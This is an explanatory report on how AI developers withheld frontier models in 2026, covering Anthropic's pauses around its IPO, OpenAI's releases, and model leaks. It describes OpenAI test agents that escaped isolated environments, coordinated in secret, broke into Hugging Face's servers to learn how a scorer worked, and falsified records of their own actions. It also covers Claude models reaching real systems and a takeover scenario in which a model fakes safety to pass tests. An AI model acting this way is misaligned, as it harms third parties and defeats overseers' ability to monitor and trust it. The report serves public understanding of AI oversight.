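In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on a benchmark of professional work, at less than a third of the cost per task. ASCII.jp reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first released model to reach OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, which concerns the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI tightened its restrictions on risky cyber requests at the same time.

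OpenAI had strong commercial reasons not to cancel a second flagship model in a row. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. This timing does not show that OpenAI hurried the model.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
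| Planned length | none announced | none, because OpenAI cancelled the release |
| Actual length | 27 days | unreleased as of 18 November, with a successor out after 50 days |
| Who could end it | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What ended it | OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards were sufficient | no release, but GPT-6.2 Astra took its place |
| What reached outsiders | access for testers, including the UK's AISI | no reported access |

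That autumn, OpenAI began to write down rules for such decisions. On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's aspiration was for these documents to be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

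*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published the day after it released GPT-6.2 Astra, describes a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal deployment, and another before it goes to customers. It cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time. The reviews are internal. OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" examine the results, which does not commit it to involving either in a particular release.

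## Anthropic's release pause around its stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed some launches and moved back the training of its next model. He described four separate measures, but only one of them, a pause in releases with no stated length, keeps a usable model from the public. Several headlines inaccurately reported the announcement as a six-week delay of Anthropic's next release.

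### Four measures in one essay

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause has delayed what he calls "some model launches" and will last until Anthropic improves the classifiers. He wrote that the pause was recent but gave no end date.

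Anthropic also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, which Amodei did not name, while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. In February the company had kept Mythos Preview from most staff for 24 hours. Amodei did not give the length of the newer delay.

The six weeks apply to a model that does not exist yet. Anthropic moved the start of the model's pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns from a very large body of data, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then with its progress on safety and security.

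As the last measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei called the wait an experiment, and the law he proposes would make companies wait 60 to 90 days.

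Some reports treated these measures as one. CyberScoop presents the six weeks as a delay in public release and staff use. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a delay in training but treats it as a pause in release. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) distinguishes the measures in the article, but its headline could lead readers to expect a new model in January, when pretraining is only due to start. According to *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026), Anthropic tells investors that training a frontier model can take weeks or months, and the company would still have to test the result.

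### Why Anthropic delayed the training as well as the release

A developer can improve its misuse classifiers after training, while it withholds the finished model. Protection against theft has to be ready earlier, because the weights exist as soon as training begins and a thief who copied a late checkpoint would have most of the finished model. The developer also has to choose the training data before the run, because changing it later could mean repeating the run.

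Anthropic's plans for the extra weeks fit this explanation. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It is also replacing outside software with its own, written partly with Claude's help, and improving its pretraining data and the practice tasks it uses in reinforcement learning. Before it adopts a significant new training method, it assesses whether the method is safe and whether it can still monitor the resulting model. Amodei wrote that the company had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

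The staff transfers may set Anthropic back more than the six-week pause. In recent months it moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). Nolan reports that these moves are indefinite. More than 100 others are now moving too, including several of the most senior people who work on capabilities. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so 100 people are about 2% of its staff. But they come from the teams that build the models, where the share must be considerably higher.

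Amodei wrote that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the pretraining delay. Over the preceding weekend, rumours had spread in the industry that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Nolan reports that the company had not confirmed the rumours and that some experts thought them overblown.

Anthropic had, however, suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations and stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning because some of its models had reached real computer systems during tests, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The article also covers the pretraining delay, which is separate from these pauses.

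### The prospectus and the sales calendar

A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to publish a prospectus describing its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent a confidential draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The public version, released on 26 October and quoted by Tech Trenches, disclosed that Anthropic had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft.

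| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the listing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic submits its confidential draft prospectus | 171 before |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his first essay on pacing AI development | 68 before |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 before |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes the prospectus, including the pretraining delay | 24 before |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 10 before |
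| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading | 0 |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes his second essay | 11 after |

Tech Trenches treats the delays in the prospectus and the essay as the same delay. The lengths are compatible, since six weeks is more than a month. The dates are compatible too, but a delay of exactly six weeks would move the start from November to January only if pretraining had been due on 20 November or later. In that case, Anthropic disclosed the delay at least 25 days before the run was due to begin. There would then have been no run to stop, so NDTV's headline about halted training would be wrong, as would the statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) that Anthropic had paused training.

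Another possibility is that the prospectus describes an earlier postponement, which Anthropic later added to. According to reports on the prospectus, the purpose was to protect weights and other intellectual property, while Amodei also gave better alignment as a reason in November. This slight difference may mean that Anthropic broadened its plans over those five weeks, or that it emphasised theft to investors because theft would cost them money.

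The release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 is harder to reconcile with a pause in releases. The pause may have begun after 9 November, or Anthropic may not count an update to an existing model as a new frontier model. The two models may also have been among the postponed launches and come out once their classifiers were ready. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions both the pause and the recent updates without reconciling them. Without a start date or the names of the postponed models, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

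Tech Trenches argues that the only delays were to a training run outsiders cannot see and some newer models, while "what sells this quarter arrived on schedule". But outsiders have not seen the schedule for the 5.2 models either, so they cannot know whether those models were on time. A stronger argument is that Anthropic had new products to sell both just before the listing and during the pause. OpenAI was in a similar position when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while that model's predecessor was on sale.

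### Pressure from investors and critics

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A long pause would reduce that revenue because some customers would leave for a rival with a better model, though many would keep using the models they had. Anthropic's growth had also slowed, from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Since late 2025 it had committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay even if business is poor.

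Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, and that pauses in training could delay revenue, Yeni Safak reports. The company also acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Outside shareholders cannot vote to end a pause because, as thezvi reports, Anthropic's founders collectively control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many other shares the company issues. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the listing raised another $81 billion, so six weeks without a training run would not threaten its survival. Investors who dislike a delay can still sell their shares, which would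 make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money or pay employees in stock.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November and closed 15.9% higher, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which Tech Trenches points out forced index funds to buy. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so the news about pretraining was mostly old. The shares may also have been rebounding, because Anthropic's market value had fallen from $2 trillion on the first day of trading to around $1.3 trillion.

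Other groups wanted Anthropic to slow down more. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Fortune had also reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Amodei may have been trying to answer these critics, and by 30 November he no longer had to worry about the company's offering price.

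Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic presented the same delay as a risk before the listing and as evidence of safety leadership afterwards. At least part of this has an innocent explanation, because a prospectus has to list anything that might hurt the business, and US law restricts how a company may promote itself while it is selling shares. These rules don't fully explain the difference, since Amodei published his first essay in September, after the company had filed its draft.

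thezvi had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors working inside the company) but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The essay went further, because a pretraining delay and a 14-day wait are small steps that Anthropic took without its rivals. Amodei still wrote that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable".

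### How much the 14-day wait changes

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying how fast the company's research was moving. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. About 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Constantin reports that Anthropic had recently said it reached its internal threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

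If those findings are right, keeping a new model out of capabilities research slows that research somewhat. But researchers can keep using the previous model for those two weeks, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it. Two weeks is also short compared with how long Anthropic has had a model before the public. Its staff used Mythos Preview for 15 weeks before the company released Fable 5, and under the new rule they could have used it to improve later models for 13 of those weeks.

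It is also unclear when the 14 days begin, since work on a model usually continues after the main training run. If Anthropic counts from the end of that run, the wait could end while the model is still unfinished and of little use to researchers. If it counts from the last adjustment, staff may already have used a good checkpoint for weeks. Either way, the rule would have less effect than it appears to.

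The exemption raises a similar problem. It lets Anthropic use the new model immediately for work on alignment, security and safety, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what belongs in those categories. Some work could be classed as either safety or capabilities research. For example, a better way to train a model to follow instructions could make it safer and more useful, and safety and capabilities teams often share software.

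thezvi's reading of the prospectus suggests why Anthropic might be tempted to interpret the exemption broadly. It describes using AI to improve AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. The wait is still useful as a trial. Anthropic will learn how much a two-week restriction disrupts its work, which would help legislators decide whether a wait of 60 or 90 days is practical.

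### Whether anyone outside can check

Tech Trenches makes the most direct criticism of the pretraining delay, which is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the delay, and it decides for itself when the security and alignment work is good enough.

Companies also change their internal schedules for ordinary reasons, such as a data centre opening late or researchers wanting to try another design first. Anthropic could have moved a training run for several reasons and mentioned only the most flattering one. To know why it moved the run, outsiders would need to see the original plan and the decision to change it, not just the start date.

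#### Liability for a false prospectus

Despite its own criticism, Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

The prospectus is good evidence that the delay is real, because investors can sue over a material false statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. It is weaker evidence for the details. The reported wording covers a recent decision, a delay of more than a month and protection against theft, but does not give a November start date. The prospectus also came out before Amodei announced the release pause and the 14-day wait.

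Now that the shares are trading, investors could also sue over a false claim in the essay. They would generally have to show that the company knew the claim was false or was reckless about it, and that it mattered to the share price. Few investors are likely to sue over researchers using a new model on day 10 instead of day 15. Missing the January date wouldn't make the original statement false, because a company can change its plans. Liability therefore gives Anthropic a reason to be truthful about whether the delay exists, but it doesn't require the company to show anyone the evidence.

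#### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could provide more detailed checks. CyberScoop reports that METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are working inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models. Someone with an ordinary employee's access to training plans and computing records could confirm when pretraining was due to begin and when it did, and could see which projects used a new model during its first two weeks.

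Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge whether a project counts as capabilities or safety work. But Tech Trenches points out that he did not say anyone would check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model or publish the record. Having an evaluator present is only a partial answer until Anthropic asks the evaluator to check this and lets them report the result.

AI companies limit what evaluators can see and publish. thezvi argues that the companies are doing something valuable by letting evaluators in, but are not giving them the full access they promised, to protect intellectual property. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its study of research speed. Training schedules are commercially sensitive too, although an evaluator could confirm that a run started at least six weeks late without revealing anything about the model.

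The release pause is easier to observe, because anyone can see whether Anthropic puts a new model on sale. But outsiders can't tell from a month without a launch whether a finished model is waiting for better classifiers or no model is finished. Anthropic could make the pause easier to verify by naming the waiting models, as it did with Mythos Preview, and by publishing the standard the classifiers must meet.

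### What rivals did

Anthropic's rivals did not visibly slow down during these weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's listing. In late October, thezvi described Google's Argon, a model in its Gemini 4 series, as still in its evaluation period, so Google was also holding back a model for testing. On 29 November, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities. Amodei's essay came out the next day, and Anthropic was about to restrict self-improvement for 14 days at a time.

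OpenAI changed its public position. On 30 November it published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Brockman. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose control of it, and they asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. In a post on X, Altman called for limits on how smart such systems can become relative to people.

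OpenAI's statement addresses a more distant danger than Anthropic's delays do. It sets no numerical limit, timetable or enforcement body, as Tech Trenches notes, so it does not oblige OpenAI to postpone any particular model. Amodei hopes that companies will copy each other's responsible practices, partly because job candidates and customers reward them. The two announcements appeared on the same day, so OpenAI's is not evidence that it was copying Anthropic.

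### What was undecided on 4 December

Four days after the essay, all four measures still depended on Anthropic's own judgement. The table shows their status on 4 December. Its figures for how much of the pretraining delay had passed are based on the earliest and latest possible start dates in November.

| | Release pause | Pretraining delay | 14-day wait | Limit on internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
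| Planned length | none announced | at least six weeks | 14 days for each new frontier model | none announced |
| Time served | unknown | between 4 and 33 days | no reported use yet | unknown |
| Who can end it | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What would end it | better misuse classifiers | enough progress on security and alignment | the passage of 14 days | not stated, but Anthropic was strengthening its monitoring and controls |
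| What reached outsiders | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, before or during the pause | nothing, because the model does not exist | no restriction on public access | no reported access |

At least four weeks of the pretraining delay therefore remained, and Anthropic could extend it in January. Amodei gave no measurable target for the security and alignment work, so an extension could mean the work had gone badly or the company had raised its standard. If Anthropic launched a clearly more capable model, that would suggest the release pause had ended, but outsiders would have to take the company's word that better classifiers were the reason.

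Anthropic had not announced that any evaluator would confirm the start of pretraining. As a listed company, it will have to publish an annual report in early 2027. If the report gives the start date, investors will have a statement they can hold the company to, though they will not have seen the original plan.

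## How withheld models leak or act outside the company

A hold is meant to restrict a model to the developer and its chosen testers and partners. Outsiders can still learn that the model exists, gain access to it, or obtain a copy of its weights, and the model's own actions during tests can have effects outside the company. The developer can undo only some of the resulting damage.

| What gets out | Example | What the developer can still do |
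|---|---|---|
| News | Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | nothing about the news itself, though news alone lets nobody use the model |
| Access | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | cut the users off, but not take back what they have obtained |
| Weights | Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | very little, because copies keep circulating |
| The model's own actions | OpenAI's test agents, July 2026 | shut the model down and help with repairs, but not recall copied data |

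### News of Mythos, March 2026

Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for 30 days when the public first heard of it. Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026), which Fortune published on 26 March, revealed that the company had left a draft announcement where anyone could find it. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, had found the material separately.

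The leak happened because the system behind Anthropic's website made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private (Nolan, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, 2026). Pauwels counted close to 3,000 unpublished files. Anthropic closed the file store the day Fortune told it about the problem, blamed human error, and confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of early customers.

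The leak came 12 days before the official announcement and probably did little harm. Attackers learned that a model with unusual hacking skills existed but could not use it. Rivals learned that Anthropic had finished training a model in a new size class, larger than its Opus series.

The draft is useful evidence about Anthropic's motives because the company wrote it before it had any public reaction to manage. It already contained the plan to give defenders a head start. It also described the model as expensive to run and not ready for general release, which gives some support to the suspicion that a shortage of computing power contributed to the decision to withhold it.

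### Access to Mythos, April 2026

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the limited preview, a handful of people in a private online forum began using Mythos Preview without permission. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made this public two weeks later, relying on documents and an anonymous source. The source backed up the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group combined that person's access with information from a data breach at another company.

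Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. The source also made the uncorroborated claim that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. On 23 April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's report that the group still had access. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so it is unclear how long the access lasted.

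The group seems to have done no damage. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that it used the model for harmless jobs such as building simple websites. According to SiliconANGLE, the group avoided hacking tasks so that it wouldn't be noticed. An intruder who asks for a website looks like any other user. But Anthropic's classifiers monitored preview partners' requests without blocking them, so if the same settings applied in the contractor's environment, an intruder willing to risk detection could have got substantial hacking help before anyone stepped in.

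David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access. For example, if 3,000 people each had an independent 1 in 3,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. OpenAI's researchers had also warned in 2019 that additional partners make a leak more likely. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations to its programme in June.

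Lindner also said that if a random forum had got in, China already had too. He gave no evidence, and the group relied on an insider, so a foreign government would have needed to find its own. But the group came to light because somebody talked to a reporter, whereas a spy agency would have kept quiet.

Publicity may have made the model a more attractive target. Tim Mackey of the security firm Black Duck Software told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing had in effect set hackers a challenge. The leak was also embarrassing because the programme was meant to put defenders first, yet the forum group had Mythos before the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency did (Tech Brew, 2026).

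### Leaks of weights

Anthropic could in principle end the group's access at any time, because the weights stayed on servers. Meta could not do this with LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. On 24 February 2023, it announced the models and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, an anonymous user posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not remove those that people had already downloaded. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on ordinary laptops.

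Meta released LLaMA to selected people for research, much like the release of the larger versions of GPT-2 four years earlier. But Meta shared the weights widely, so a single recipient could make them available to everyone. In July 2023, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download, with few limits on commercial use.

A confirmed leak in January 2024 followed a similar route. A model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face, and Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of one of Mistral's older models. Mistral lost little because it had better models by then, but it too had relied on other companies' staff to keep its model private.

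No public account of the 2026 holds mentions stolen weights. This is only weak evidence that none were stolen, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a thief has reason to hide the theft. Developers evidently take the risk seriously. Anthropic cited it as a reason for postponing a training run, and OpenAI tightened control over its weights after its models broke into another company's systems.

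### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran many copies of the models as agents, each supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. Some agents got round the restrictions, communicated with one another and attacked Hugging Face, although no person had told them to.

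The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, and around this time an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline after an outage |
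| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, stops the tests and tells Hugging Face |
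| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

OpenAI took 12 days to discover the activity that began on 8 July, and by then Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion. Agents had first reached the internet without permission 55 days before OpenAI linked them to the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded to some of them earlier. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

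#### Which models were unreleased

A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. The model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Only a few employees used it. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model", which suggested an upcoming product, but a week later it clarified that the model was an internal prototype.

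GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had already released it to the public on 9 July, two days before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. On 19 July, a third model, which was unreleased, gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own services. It came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but had different later training. OpenAI does not list it among the models that attacked Hugging Face.

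#### Scale and motive

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to OpenAI, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other internal data. They also used accounts on four other services.

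OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to tasks that may have had no solution. The agents looked for ways to cheat on these tasks instead of giving up. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

In July, OpenAI wrote that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' messages and written reasoning and concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Many agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer did no such check, so the attack could not have improved their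 results.

Some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was wrong and declined to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful alterations, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Developers rely on such records to decide whether a withheld model is safe to release. In these cases the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and left their written reasoning alone, so investigators could still see what had happened.

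OpenAI asked the three independent investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, Fortune (2026) reports. That mostly excluded the missed warnings in May and June and the later break-in at OpenAI itself, so the public has only OpenAI's account of much of what happened in those events. The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment from the company for the assessment. They let OpenAI remove non-public information before publication, and reported that the removals did not affect their conclusions except where they noted otherwise.

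#### Consequences, and similar incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI isolated the research model's weights in restricted storage, removed other copies and shut down related models. It rebuilt the affected systems and delayed its frontier training runs. It found no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face could change its passwords and keys, but the agents had moved data to other services, in some cases to public pages, and nobody can be sure of erasing every copy.

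Anthropic reviewed its tests and disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models were running without their cyber safeguards, and a test environment built by a partner company was mistakenly connected to the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By 10 September, Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts and raised the count to four evaluations, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The same partner had built all four evaluations.

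In a separate incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AISI, which had deliberately given the model internet access. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers went against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

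The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents share a cause that is hard to remove. Testers run a model without its usual safeguards, so it can be most dangerous while it is being evaluated. OpenAI later found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it had not used them in these tests. It estimated that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

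Testers have to remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do without them, but they can keep the monitors running and disconnect the test from the internet. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in training or evaluation.

### Whether a hold should cover the company's own staff

OpenAI did not plan to release its research model, so the model was never going to face a release review. When a developer does plan a release, its staff can usually use the model in the meantime, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview for 15 weeks. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay published in the summer of 2026 on a blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that this internal use can make a hold counterproductive. The author's main concern is takeover, in which an AI system, or a few people who control one, seizes power over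 everyone else.

In this argument, a company uses a new model for its own AI research, and the model helps build a more capable successor, which the company releases. If the successor is able and inclined to take over, it does so then. Otherwise, the company uses it to help build the next model, and the cycle repeats.

The author argues that the crucial mistake comes before the release that leads to disaster, when the company hands its research to a model with bad goals, because the successor's goals depend on the model that built it. Testing the successor before release may not prevent the disaster, since by then it may be capable enough to pass the tests by pretending to be safe or to influence the decision to release it. Competition would add to the pressure to release it.

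Delaying only the public release also widens the gap between the models a company has and those everyone else can see. Governments and the public get less time to react, a few people have sole use of the best models, and outside safety researchers cannot work with them. The author believes that a limited preview such as Project Glasswing provides few of the benefits of a full release, and therefore tentatively recommends that developers not delay a release unless they also slow down development and internal use.

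#### How strong the argument is

The author accepts that early release has downsides. They think delay probably reduces criminal misuse in the short term but is likely to be harmful in the long term, and they are unsure about the medium term. Early release also lets rivals use the model in their own research or train on its answers, and the author thinks the resulting acceleration of the whole field is plausibly the biggest downside.

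The essay also suggests that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model posed little risk of a global catastrophe. Anthropic agreed that this risk was low but withheld the model because it could help criminals break into ordinary systems. The essay gives little weight to this kind of damage, which can be serious without being a global catastrophe. Releasing Mythos in February would have let attackers use it before Project Glasswing's repair work had begun.

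The premise that internal use speeds up research has better support, from METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn. But releasing a model does not slow that research, since the company can keep using the model for it. A release makes takeover less likely only if people outside the company learn something from the model and act on it, for example by demanding limits on automated research. The essay offers little evidence about how much they would do, which is a guess about politics.

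The Hugging Face attack supports the concern about internal use, because a model the public could not see did serious harm while its developer was barely watching. It does not support earlier release, because the attack happened during testing, which OpenAI would have had to do before releasing the model anyway.

#### What AI researchers expected

Many people in the field expected the gap between internal and public models to grow. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. Twenty gave a clear answer about what AI companies would do with models that can speed up AI research. Half of those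 20 expected the companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government action.

The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Ten interviewees mentioned limited computing power, since chips that serve customers cannot run research. Ten cited the need for revenue and investment as a reason to expect releases instead, and a start-up founder said that "holding a model back is expensive".

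These numbers are a rough guide to opinion, because the researchers invited 182 people whom they had not chosen at random and used Claude to sort the answers into categories. Events in 2026 have so far partly supported each side. OpenAI kept a highly capable research model to itself, but both it and Anthropic put their strongest product lines on sale within months.

#### Restricting internal use as well

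The essay's subtitle allows for a different solution, delaying development and internal deployment as well as release. One reader commented that the argument really implies this, because the risk of takeover from a model in internal use is much greater. In a footnote, the author suggests that companies should release a model before using it in their own AI research, at least once models can do nearly all of that research.

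Developers can restrict internal use, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait and OpenAI did with its August pause in work on GPT-6 Astra. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped using the research model altogether, which shows that a company can do without a model even after its researchers have come to rely on it.

A complete ban on internal use would defeat the purpose of a hold, because staff have to run a model to test it. A more practical rule would allow closely monitored testing but forbid using the model to build its successor until the tests are done. The author worries that this would delay useful evidence about how a model behaves in real work, but would prefer developers to gather that evidence where less is at stake than in AI research.

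Outsiders would find such a rule harder to check than a delayed release, because a breach would not show in what the company sells. The public learned of the July attack within days because another company was the victim. The agents' earlier unauthorised use of the internet, which an OpenAI team had noticed in late May, did not become public until August.

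## Embargoes and moratoria in other fields

AI developers have withheld models only since 2019, mostly on terms they set themselves. Other fields have had clearer rules for delays. Security researchers wait a fixed time before publishing a flaw so that the software's maker can repair it. Flu researchers once agreed to pause a dangerous line of experiments for 60 days. Drug companies cannot sell a new medicine widely until a regulator approves it, and in the United States the regulator works to a deadline.

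### Software flaws and the 90-day deadline

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can publish it at once, which warns users but also helps attackers. If the finder tells only the maker, the maker may leave the flaw unrepaired for years. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately, gives the maker a set time to distribute a patch, and then publishes the details. The length of the wait is a convention. According to Sophos, the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, publishes after 45 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, publishes after 120 days.

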